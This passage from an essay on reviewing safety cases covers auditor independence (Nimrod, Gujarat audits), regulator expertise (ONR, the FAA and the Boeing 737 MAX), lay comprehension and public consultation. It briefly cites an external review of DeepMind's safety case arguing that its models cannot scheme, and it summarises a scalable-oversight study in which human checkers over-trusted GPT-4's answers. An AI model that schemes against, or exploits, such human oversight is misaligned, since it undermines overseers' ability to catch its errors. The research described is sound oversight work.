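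Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, compared people's public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The public and private answers were consistent, so the researchers concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

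If professional reviewers are biased in the same way, penalties for dishonesty won't remove the bias, because the reviewers don't think they are being dishonest. A bonus for accuracy may not remove it either. Auditors in Gujarat received the bonus alongside random assignment and central payment, and Moore and his colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that it would work as well for auditors whose clients still chose them. But a bonus on its own might greatly reduce deliberate misreporting, which seems to have been common in Gujarat.

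Affiliation biased these participants, and it can develop without a fee from the client. An assessor who spends two years in meetings with a developer's engineers may come to see the project as they do, even if a central fund pays for the work. The experiments did not involve safety cases. Professional assessors may have habits that protect them from this bias, but they may also face stronger pressure because a relationship with a major client can last for years.

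Bias doesn't explain everything about the Nimrod. It can make someone misread a report, but QinetiQ's staff hadn't read BAE's reports at all. Wanting to stay on good terms with the customer could still explain why they didn't insist on seeing more before they signed.

### The cost of distance

Reviewers who have no ties to a system may also know very little about it. Haddon-Cave complained that the ministry's teams routinely outsourced safety cases to consultants who had little practical knowledge of operating or maintaining the aircraft or vehicle, and who might never have seen one. He was criticizing the consultants as authors, but a reviewer with the same background would also have trouble spotting their mistakes.

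He recalls similar evidence from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A senior railway inspector told Cullen that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Another witness, a former inspector, said auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. He thought the auditors' lack of skill might be partly to blame. These are opinions from experienced people, and nobody has counted how many flaws outsiders and insiders find in the same safety case.

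A distant reviewer also depends more on what the developer chooses to show. At the Nimrod handover, BAE's presentation was misleading, and an adviser who had not read the reports had nothing to compare it with. This dependence can also make a reviewer cautious about criticism. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of an AI developer's work, expects external reviewers to counter confirmation bias and conflicted incentives, but warns that publishing their criticism could discourage developers from sharing future safety cases.

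Haddon-Cave recommended bringing the writing of safety cases back inside the armed forces, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He quotes an RAF commander who said these people know most about how the aircraft operate and have the greatest personal interest in their safety. A mechanic at Kinloss was not financially independent of the RAF, but would have had good reason to care about fuel near a hot pipe.

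However, familiarity can also lead reviewers to overlook hazards. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but the leaks did not cause alarm because people had come to see them as normal. An outsider unfamiliar with the Nimrod might have asked why anyone tolerated the leaks. Regulators face a similar trade-off when they delegate certification to a manufacturer's own engineers, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

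### Four kinds of independence

These cases involve at least four kinds of independence, and a reviewer can have any one of them without the others. The table shows how each applies to the infusion pump.

| Kind | What it could mean for the pump's assessor | Evidence that it improves reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A central fund pays the same fee whatever the verdict | Strong for pollution audits, but only in combination with other changes |
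| Appointment | The regulator assigns the assessor, and the manufacturer can't replace them | The same experiment, with the same limitation |
| Career | The assessor doesn't need future work or a job from the manufacturer | Mostly indirect |
| Viewpoint | The assessor lists the ways a pump could kill someone before reading the manufacturer's list | Good evidence that shared beliefs do harm, but little on how to prevent it |

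There is a fairly strong case for changing both who pays the assessor and who appoints it. Nobody has tried this with safety cases, but a client's power to choose and pay its own assessor is much the same in both settings. Central payment alone has less support, because a manufacturer that still picked the assessor could keep picking a lenient one.

Career independence is harder to separate from the other kinds. Random assignment in Gujarat also kept auditors from winning next year's contract by pleasing this year's plant, which may explain part of the benefit. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ was anxious about losing business. A former senior RAF officer also told Haddon-Cave that by 2004 people who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of their budgets, rather than airworthiness as in the past. That pressure applied inside the ministry, where there was no outside client to please. An in-house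 reviewer whose promotion depends on the project's manager may therefore be no freer than a consultant.

The evidence on independence of viewpoint is mainly about what happens without it. Journal reviewers are harder on results that contradict their own theories, affiliation distorts even private judgements, and three organisations with different interests all assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Changing who pays for the review would not have corrected that assumption. RAF inspectors, who belonged to the same service that flew the Nimrod, did question the fleet's safety in 1998, after the service's commanders had explicitly asked for a wide-ranging independent review.

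The rail industry's scale for matching assessors to risk measures only how separate the assessor is on an organisation chart. QinetiQ was a separate organisation from both BAE Systems and the ministry's project team, so it would have met even the strictest level. To learn more about an assessor's independence, a client could ask who chose them, who can dismiss them, where their next contract is likely to come from, and whether they already believe the system is safe.

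## Can regulators judge arguments written by people who know more than they do?

A regulator usually has the independence that QinetiQ lacked. A developer can't choose its regulator, dismiss it or offer it the next contract. But the developer has spent years on the system, and the regulator may have only a few specialists and a few months to review it.

Tim Kelly, a safety-case researcher at the University of York, listed this "knowledge imbalance" in slides from 2011 as a reason to require safety cases. If developers know more about their products than regulators do, they should have to write down their reasoning. Habli and colleagues cite Kelly's 2008 article on whether safety cases were working for a different imbalance, between the skills of developers and assessors. A safety case can give regulators knowledge they lack about the product, but a regulator without the skill to judge an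 argument gains little from seeing it in full.

### How Britain's nuclear regulator reads a safety case

Operating a nuclear installation in Britain requires a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case. ONR's inspectors specialise in subjects such as structural engineering, reactor faults and human factors, and they assess the case against a published set of principles. ONR released a revised draft of these principles for consultation as *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026).

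The principles describe the usual qualities of a good safety case, such as accuracy, completeness and openness about weaknesses and uncertainties, but the verdict still depends on the inspector's judgement. The inspector decides which principles apply to a given plant, and should look for an overall balance of safety instead of enforcing each principle rigidly. A company may even depart from the principles if it can assure the inspector that the outcome is equally safe.

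Inspectors cannot check every page with the same care, so ONR tells them to sample. They should spend most effort where the nuclear risk is greatest, and take into account novelty, uncertainty and what they know about the company's performance. ONR's *Risk informed and targeted engagements (RITE) policy* describes the aim as regulation that is "risk-informed and intelligence-led". Where the hazard is high or the risk uncertain, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard (how much harm the plant could do), regardless of the likelihood given in the safety case. As in an ISA's plan, the review should not be light just because the risk was wrongly estimated as low.

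Random sampling is a decent test of whether a safety case's authors were careless throughout, but a poor way to find a single fatal mistake. Suppose a safety case has 200 sections, and an inspector picks 20 at random and reads them closely enough to catch any serious flaw. If 20 of the 200 sections have such a flaw, the sample will include at least one of them about 89% of the time. If only one section has a flaw, the inspector will miss it 90% of the time. To find a single flaw, the inspector needs some idea of where to look.

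Inspectors can also ask questions. When ONR assesses a new reactor design, it puts its concerns to the designer in writing, at three levels of seriousness. A "regulatory query" is a request for clarification, a "regulatory observation" identifies a potential shortfall that the designer has to resolve, and a "regulatory issue" is serious enough to block acceptance. On some topics ONR also hires outside contractors to do their own analysis, such as repeating a calculation with different software.

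Regulators can partly make up for knowing less by asking questions, because the people who know the most then have to explain. The inspector still has to recognise a bad answer. On the Cambrian line, for example, the assessor asked the right question but accepted a review of something else as the answer.

ONR reads finished safety cases, and its guidance on inspecting safety case processes also covers how a company produces them, with the aim of getting them "right first time". Its guide to assessing safety cases has appendices on common problems and on the traps that the Nimrod Review identified. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compared practice in six British industries and noted that ONR had found common shortcomings in every quality it looks for in a safety case. ONR's inspectors therefore do find faults, but we can't tell from this how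 many they miss.

### The FDA and infusion pumps

The FDA reads safety cases for infusion pumps in different circumstances. Its guidance on them isn't legally binding. Manufacturers bring most new pumps to the American market by showing that each is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.

ONR oversees a small number of sites, each for decades. The FDA reviews many similar products, and its experience with earlier pumps can make up for some of what its reviewers don't know about a new one. That experience helps less with a hazard that no earlier pump had.

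Comparing a product with its predecessor saves a regulator a lot of work, as long as somebody notices which differences matter. American regulators made this kind of comparison when they certified the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor misreported the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) reacted by pushing the nose down. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight while the pilots fought it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one.

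The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the MAX in March 2017 as a modification of the previous 737, so Boeing had to demonstrate compliance only for the parts it had changed and the parts those changes affected. The FAA mainly checks aircraft against detailed rules, so Boeing did not submit a safety case in the British sense. But some of those rules require safety assessments, in which the manufacturer classifies possible failures by severity and argues that the serious ones are rare enough. Reviewing such an assessment takes much the same skills as reviewing a safety case.

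The FAA lets some manufacturers check compliance on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, a unit of Boeing employees did this under the oversight of an FAA office. By late 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. Three years later it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

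The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) consisted of 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, under an independent chair. They criticised the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. They did not object to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise because it gives them access to more expertise.

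### The assessment that the FAA's engineers never saw

Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, but later extended it to low speeds and gave it much more power to push the nose down. In 2016, after this change, a revised hazard assessment concluded that it could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds and did not send the revised assessment to the FAA.

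The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the department's internal watchdog, compiled a timeline of the certification. Press accounts of its findings, including AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), show that only some people at the FAA learned of the stronger MCAS.

| Who at the FAA | Knew of the change? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Flight test pilots | Yes | Flew the aircraft in the last months of certification |
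| Engineer who reviewed the system safety assessment | No | Recommended letting Boeing take over oversight of the system |
| Official who dealt with the pilots' manual | No | Agreed to remove all mention of MCAS |

Some of this was deliberate. According to minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting, officials decided to describe MCAS as a modification of an existing system so that the FAA would not require more pilot training. Disorder also contributed. JATR found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across revisions of older documents. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, while the details and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

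A regulator that concentrates on what is new needs a way to identify it. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight* quotes OIG's later finding that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, so the FAA didn't focus on it. JATR thought MCAS should have counted as new because it differed in important ways from an earlier version on a Boeing tanker.

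### Could a reviewer have caught the mistake?

JATR's members believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to changes that made the aircraft safer. A careful outsider might have questioned the weakest step in Boeing's argument. Like the infusion pump's free-flow alarm, it depended on somebody responding in time.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser, a control surface on the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees. Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome that. But test pilots know which fault is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. JATR found no studies to support the guidance, and cited a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took much longer even when they expected the event.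 A reader with argument expertise could have asked what would happen if the pilot took ten seconds, a question answered in Boeing's revised assessment.

JATR also questioned a calculation that only a specialist would be likely to doubt. The probability of a "hazardous" MCAS failure had to be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly:

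1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000.

MCAS itself could therefore fail one time in 10,000 and still meet the requirement. In JATR's view, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for this calculation. A reviewer who didn't know the guidance behind the figure would see only that the multiplication was correct.

### Forty-five people overseeing 1,500

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Boeing's unit had about 1,500. The FAA assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of them were new engineers with limited experience of airworthiness. They had to review the work the FAA had kept and audit the work it had delegated. The agency also had very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, although the safety of MCAS depended on how quickly pilots would react.

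JATR concluded that the shortage "may have contributed" to too few FAA specialists being involved. More engineers could not have reviewed a document that Boeing never sent, but a larger and more experienced office would have had more time to ask for it and a better chance of noticing that a small modification had become a powerful one.

The Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had knowledge that the FAA's engineers lacked, but less freedom to use it to challenge their employer. JATR found signs of undue pressure on them, and Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle problems inside their own unit before involving the FAA. In OIG's earlier survey, many had reported pressure from managers.

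Investigators disagree about how to describe the failure. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the process was inadequate. In the House committee's report, Democratic staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. These explanations lead to different remedies. With a better process, the FAA would have learned more about MCAS, but a captured regulator might not have acted on the information.

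### What has changed since the crashes

In January 2019, after the first crash, the FAA analysed MCAS in detail for the first time. Several of its engineers told OIG that they had not fully understood how the system worked until then. Boeing then redesigned it, and a technical advisory board reviewed the data and tested the new version in Boeing's engineering simulator. The board found it compliant and safe, subject to several actions that Boeing and the FAA later completed, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

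Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, even in this closer review, Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure. The assumption about pilot response had been wrong the first time.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and restricts what the FAA can delegate before the agency has checked the manufacturers' assumptions about human behaviour.

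OIG made 14 recommendations in 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. Two were still open in June 2026. One is for the FAA to update its rule on modified aircraft to deal properly with new technology, a gap that allowed MCAS to pass as a minor change. In a later review, described by HSToday, OIG found that the FAA still lacked quantitative data on matters such as pilots' reactions. Without such data, the agency's engineers will find it hard to dispute a manufacturer's figure, even if they now see it.

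### What two federal assessors said

Cheng and three colleagues interviewed nine practitioners, including two assessors from a US federal certifying agency, for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* Both assessors, who had 23 and 10 years of experience, saw advantages in safety cases.

The more experienced assessor said a safety case helps a manufacturer present its work to "somebody who doesn't know anything about it" and try to convince them it is safe. It also helps the regulator explain exactly what is wrong, so the manufacturer doesn't have to guess. The other assessor said the diagrams gave an overview that was easy to keep in mind. Both had found that cases were usually easier to review when manufacturers prepared them with specialised software.

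These benefits are real, but a document clear enough to convince somebody who knows nothing about the product could also convince them of something false. The group as a whole rated size as the biggest challenge, because large safety cases are hard to navigate and understand. Some participants also worried that manufacturers, who are free to choose the argument, could leave out aspects of safety. Cheng and colleagues attributed many of the difficulties to a shortage of experienced people.

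The researchers invited 45 people, mostly practitioners whom they knew or who attended software safety events, and only nine accepted. Such a group probably includes a higher proportion of enthusiasts than the profession does.

### Should a weak regulator rely on rules instead?

Some critics think safety cases demand too much of a regulator with few staff. Sujan and colleagues cite Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, who argued that the US petrochemical industry should not adopt the British system because the US regulator had too few resources.

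The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, had a similar dispute after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Its staff proposed that the state's refineries produce safety cases and that a well-funded, technically competent regulator review them. In January 2014, two of the three board members declined to approve the proposal.

An inspector can apply a rule about rivet holes in hundreds of factories, but safety cases are harder to assess. Sujan and colleagues point out that many industries have no clear criteria for accepting one, and that an inspector who has reviewed one may learn little that applies to the next, because each has its own arguments and evidence. Leveson makes the same point. Researchers have also put more effort into helping people write safety cases than into helping them review them.

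Supporters reply that rules fail when technology changes. Wilkinson says rule-makers could never have kept up with the offshore oil industry, where even platforms that look alike usually differ in their design and equipment. He thinks detailed rules can work for American nuclear submarines because one organisation runs a small number of similar classes. An academic in Cheng's study said of new products, "You can't regulate something that doesn't exist."

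Habli and colleagues describe the McDermid Square, a diagram in British defence guidance that relates novelty to the amount of assurance needed. The less familiar the problem and the solution, the more argument and evidence the developer should provide, and the more independent the review should be. The diagram supports using safety cases for new technology. It also implies that new technology needs the strongest reviewers, whom a weak regulator is unlikely to have.

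The 737 MAX is a difficult case for supporters of both rule-based regulation and safety cases. The FAA and Boeing were following a largely rule-based process, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that as systems become more complex, complying with every rule does not necessarily make them safe. But requiring a safety case would probably not have helped much if the same 24 engineers had reviewed it and Boeing had still decided what to tell them.

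For a familiar product, a weak regulator is probably better off with rules, because inspectors can enforce a rule without understanding the whole design. For something quite new, whether a reactor or an AI model, nobody may have enough experience to write good rules. A government then has to pay for a regulator that can judge arguments, or accept that nobody outside the company is checking them properly. Most regulators can use both methods. Wilkinson points out that after Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen recommended combining rules with safety cases, and that Britain and Australia both do so.

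This conclusion rests on reasoning and a few cases. Nobody appears to have measured how many experts a regulator needs before its reviews become worthwhile.

### Are regulators losing experience?

There is little recent evidence on this, and most of it is opinion. In June 2026 the Hazards Forum, a British organisation concerned with major industrial hazards, brought together about 30 senior practitioners from industry and its regulators. The Forum's summary of their discussion, *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, describes judgement as the capability most at risk and reports that the nuclear sector, with almost 100,000 workers, is losing experience faster than it replaces it. This claim covers the whole sector, not ONR's inspectors in particular.

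Participants also said that inspectors who have never worked in an industry are poorly placed to make proportionate decisions about it, and that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation. Reviewers of scientific papers similarly disagree with each other, so industry experience might not be enough to make inspectors consistent. Companies have an interest in portraying inspectors as inexperienced or overcautious, although nobody at the meeting argued for less regulation.

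The length of the documents makes any shortage of expertise worse. According to the Hazards Forum, offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and companies write them more to satisfy the regulator than to help the people who run the plant. The Forum suggests that an experienced inspector might learn more from a day on site. A visit could reveal things that no document mentions, such as how staff respond to alarms, but someone would still need to check the calculations.

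A government-backed review of nuclear regulation criticised the sector in November 2025 for focusing on paperwork at the expense of real safety. ONR says its revised principles are part of an effort to regulate more proportionately. Colin Tait, its director of capability and standards, said in the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) that the principles would support "safe and efficient delivery" while protecting workers and the public.

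The draft principles tell companies to avoid unnecessary complexity in safety cases. Under the principles, the owner of a safety case should also make sure that any AI-generated material is suitable for its purpose, and tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. Inspectors have good reason to want this information, because a company that let AI write a difficult section may have nobody who understands the argument well enough to answer their questions.

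## What can people without technical training judge?

The Ministry of Defence wants safety cases to be "comprehensible", but that standard is vague unless it specifies who must understand them. A statistician, a ward nurse and a patient's daughter would each need a different explanation of an infusion pump's safety.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, list poor communication with the public as one way that safety work on AI could fail. They expect evaluators to condense the full safety case, which is often very large, into a short "sentencing statement" for users on why the system is safe and how to keep it safe. A user without technical training could probably follow this summary, but would have to trust the evaluator who wrote it.

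### Tables, diagrams and prose

Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, in *Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment*, tested how well readers could find facts in two descriptions of the same computer security risks. One was a table based on a US government template, with one possible attack per row. The other was a diagram in CORAS, a notation that uses arrows to link threats, weaknesses, harmful events and protective measures. The designers of CORAS drew the diagrams, so these were presumably good examples.

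In the first study, 69 students in Italy and Brazil had 40 minutes to answer 12 questions about a healthcare data network, using either the table or the diagram. In the second, 83 students in Italy used both formats, one for the healthcare network and the other for an online bank. Students had to identify, for example, which assets a particular incident could harm (a simple question) or the worst damage that a hacker or cyber criminal could do to the confidentiality of data (a harder one).

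| | Table | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| First study: share of answers given that were correct | 86% | 80% |
| First study: share of correct answers that students found | 89% | 73% |
| Second study: share of answers given that were correct | 92% | 82% |
| Second study: share of correct answers that students found | 88% | 68% |

Students with the diagram missed roughly 30% of the correct answers, while students with the table missed 11% or 12%. In earlier studies by the same group, participants thought visual methods worked better than textual ones, although the two were about equally effective. Asking readers which format they prefer may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

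People also have to learn to read diagrams. Labunets and colleagues describe an experiment by Ottensooser and colleagues in which all the participants understood written descriptions of a business process, but only students who knew the notation well understood the diagrams. A patient would similarly have to learn what each shape in a GSN diagram means.

But these experiments tested whether people could find information, which is only the start of a review. With a good table, almost anyone could find that the pump's keying-error claim rests on 300 trial programmings, but they couldn't learn from the table that 300 is far too few.

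Stålhane and Sindre (2014), in *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases*, came closer to testing review by asking non-experts to identify hazards in a simple control system. Some worked from system diagrams and others from textual use cases, which describe in words how people use a system. The diagrams were better for finding hazards in peripheral equipment, but the text was as good or better for every other kind. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, text also helped people find more "wrong patient" hazards.

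Stålhane and Sindre suggest that what a description focuses on can steer readers towards some hazards and away from others. A drawing of the infusion pump might make a reader think about the valve, while a written account of a nurse taking a bag from a cupboard and hanging it on the stand might make the same reader wonder whether the nurse could take the wrong bag.

Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, looked for alternatives to GSN because he is one of the people who struggle with diagrams. He wrote out the same small safety argument in five ways:

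- ordinary prose
- prose that labels each claim and piece of evidence
- a numbered outline
- a two-column proof like those in school geometry
- a format borrowed from the programming language LISP

The last two would suit mathematicians and programmers better than patients. Labelled prose looks more promising for the public. In that style, the pump's manufacturer would have to write something like "The evidence that free flow will not cause a fatal overdose is that an alarm sounded in 500 tests." A patient could fairly easily see from that sentence that an alarm sounding doesn't show that an overdose would be prevented.

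Holloway didn't test whether any of the five formats helped readers, and thought a fair experiment would be very difficult to design. He also asked whether it is worse for an argument to fail to convince people of something true or to convince them of something false. For a safety case, the second is usually more dangerous.

None of this research tested members of the public on safety cases. Most of the students in Labunets's studies were beginners in security, but they were studying computing or security and many already knew some modelling notations. People without that background might do worse with both formats, perhaps especially with diagrams.

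### Checking answers in an unfamiliar field

A reader who understands a claim still has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have studied a similar problem in "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. For *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the UK to check the answers that a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to difficult questions.

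Over several weeks, each participant worked through 48 questions with two possible answers each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its answer.

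GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every answer would have had the same score and saved about 16 hours of research. Participants were right 73% of the time with the guiding questions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they picked up some useful evidence. But many took it as confirmation when they found nothing that contradicted the answer. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed" a wrong answer and concluded that the AI must be correct.

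That reasoning isn't always bad. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and 20 minutes of research exposes 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Of the remaining 90, 75 are right, or about 83%. A careful reader who finds no error in an answer should therefore become somewhat more confident in it, even though 15 of those 90 are wrong. But the reader's confidence in the 10 exposed answers should drop sharply, which would lower the average for wrong answers. In the experiment that average rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding no error.

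The guiding questions may have failed because they weren't very good. Specialists judged that only 39% of the questions for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. In an earlier experiment with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues showed some participants the model's arguments for both answers. Those participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

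Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2022, in which people working with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on general-knowledge questions, people who talked to the model for longer were more often wrong. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This is a sensible way to get a good score, but people who do it can't catch the model's errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

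A nurse could easily read the pump's safety case in the same way, judging the alarm herself and trusting the manufacturer about the software. If she looked up the bolus timer online, she would probably find nothing to contradict the manufacturer, because the evidence that the software has changed is in the company's own records.

Recchia and colleagues tested only simple methods and questions with two possible answers, and they say that little can be learned from their results about stronger methods, such as a longer debate between two AI systems. Today's models are also far more capable than the one they used, so any single answer is more likely to be correct, but the remaining errors are probably harder for a lay reader to spot.

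### What the sheep farmers knew

The freelancers mostly researched subjects they had no experience of. People who work with a system every day may know things about it that its experts don't. The best-known example comes from the hills of Cumbria in north-west England, where rain in May 1986 deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne interviewed sheep farmers there about the scientific advice they received.

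Government scientists first said that the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst-affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but it became indefinite. The last restrictions ended 26 years later, in June 2012 (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

Nisbet's figures show why three weeks had seemed reasonable. Samples of lamb contained 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, and the limit was 1,000. Lambs excrete about half of their caesium every 12 days, so if they took in no more, the level should have fallen below the limit in about a week and reached roughly 450 in three. The scientists had studied clay soils, which keep plants from absorbing caesium. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, so the grass kept absorbing caesium and the sheep kept eating the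 grass.

Spotting this mistake took knowledge of soil chemistry, and Wynne doesn't report that any farmer spotted it. The farmers did spot a different one. Scientists wanted to test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite on the ground would reduce contamination, so they fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers warned that hill sheep are used to roaming freely and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

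The farmers also knew they couldn't follow the official advice to keep their lambs until contamination fell. They normally sold the lambs in late summer and autumn, before the small amount of valley grass ran out. Keeping them longer meant buying feed or letting the flock go hungry. A scientist who considered only the caesium would have thought waiting was the cautious choice.

The biologist Lewis Wolpert was unimpressed by this kind of research in *Woolly thinking in the field*, his Times Higher Education review of a book that included Wynne's study. He accepted that the scientists had wrongly ignored the farmers' advice, but he was not surprised by the book's main finding that local people had great difficulty understanding science and distrusted experts. Irwin and Wynne replied in *Lessons at the sharp end* that people who deal with such disputes in practice recognise complexities that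 Wolpert dismissed.

Both sides have a point, because the farmers had no scientific training but were experts on sheep. Many suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site instead of Chernobyl, but they couldn't check this using what they knew about sheep. The case is good evidence for consulting people with practical experience, but not for asking the general public to check technical claims.

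Auditing the safety argument for an infusion pump means asking nurses and patients who have used the pump. A nurse could say how often staff ignore alarms. A patient might mention that visiting relatives press the bolus button while the patient is asleep. The manufacturer's tests of the timer would not reveal this, and a pharmacist who had never spent a night on the ward might not think of it.

Practical experience can also reveal harms that experts haven't considered. In 1997 radiation specialists discussed alternatives to the sheep restrictions with farmers and other groups. One proposal was to give each animal a slow-release dose of Prussian blue, which reduces caesium absorption. According to Nisbet, the groups rejected many of the proposals, partly because some would have damaged the lamb's image as a natural product or harmed protected land. Comparing only radiation levels would have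 missed both problems.

### Consulting the public on a reactor

British regulators invite public comments when they assess a new reactor design. Between December 2016 and March 2017, they consulted the public on the UK ABWR, a reactor designed by the Japanese company Hitachi-GE. The regulators held workshops and drop-in sessions, and published a summary for readers who didn't want the full technical document. Separately, anyone could send comments on the design to the company through its website, and the regulators could see the comments and the replies.

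The Environment Agency's *GDA Consultation Document for UK ABWR* excluded questions about the safety and security of the reactor design, the need for nuclear power and the choice of sites from the formal consultation. ONR assesses safety and security, while the Environment Agency and its Welsh counterpart assess the effects on the environment, such as radioactive waste. But many people at the meetings wanted to discuss the excluded subjects, particularly accidents. One participant pointed out that accidents also affect the environment.

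*Evaluation of the consultation and engagement on the Generic Design Assessment*, by the consultancy Icarus Collective (2018), concluded that public comments were unlikely to change the regulators' assessments. It gave three reasons: the regulators were confident in their own long and thorough review, many comments were outside the consultation's scope, and useful comments on a reactor design take expertise and time that most people don't have. One official said that responses had led to changes only a few times, but still considered the exercise good value.

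The Environment Agency's consultation on a Chinese design, the UK HPR1000, attracted somewhat more responses in 2021.

| | UK ABWR | UK HPR1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal responses | 35 | 52 |
| Comments through the company's website | 83 | 73 |
| Safety and security of the design in scope | No | No |
| Findings left for a future operator | 17 | 45 |
| Outcome | Accepted | Accepted |

Before the second consultation, the Environment Agency had identified six potential issues that the designers would have to resolve before construction, and 45 lesser findings. According to its *Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (2021), the agency closed all six issues after the company supplied more information, and there were still 45 findings at the end. Many respondents had raised specific technical points, and the agency says it considered them all, so comments may have influenced the details.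 But in its summary of the outcome, the agency doesn't attribute any change in the design or the decision to the public.

The timing probably limited what the public could change. The regulators asked for views on the UK ABWR three years into their assessment, after reaching preliminary conclusions. They have kept a similar order for a newer Rolls-Royce reactor. According to *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*, public consultation comes in the third step, after an assessment that normally takes about two years. If residents are most useful for pointing out hazards and harms that specialists have missed, it would make more sense to ask them before the specialists decide what to assess.

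Icarus Collective thought the main benefits of the UK ABWR consultation were openness and better relationships, but opinions on trust were mixed. Some participants appreciated meeting the regulators in person, while one called consultation "window dressing". The regulators invited Hitachi-GE to the events to answer technical questions, which made some people suspect that the company and its regulators were working together.

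### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

These results support a serious objection to letting the public review safety cases. A company can hire good writers, and lay readers can't reliably tell a sound technical argument from one that merely sounds convincing. Trying to check the argument may make them more confident in a mistake. Those who volunteer are also unlikely to represent everyone at risk. The responses on the UK ABWR came from councils, campaign groups and industry, among others, and a few dozen replies can't show what millions of people think.

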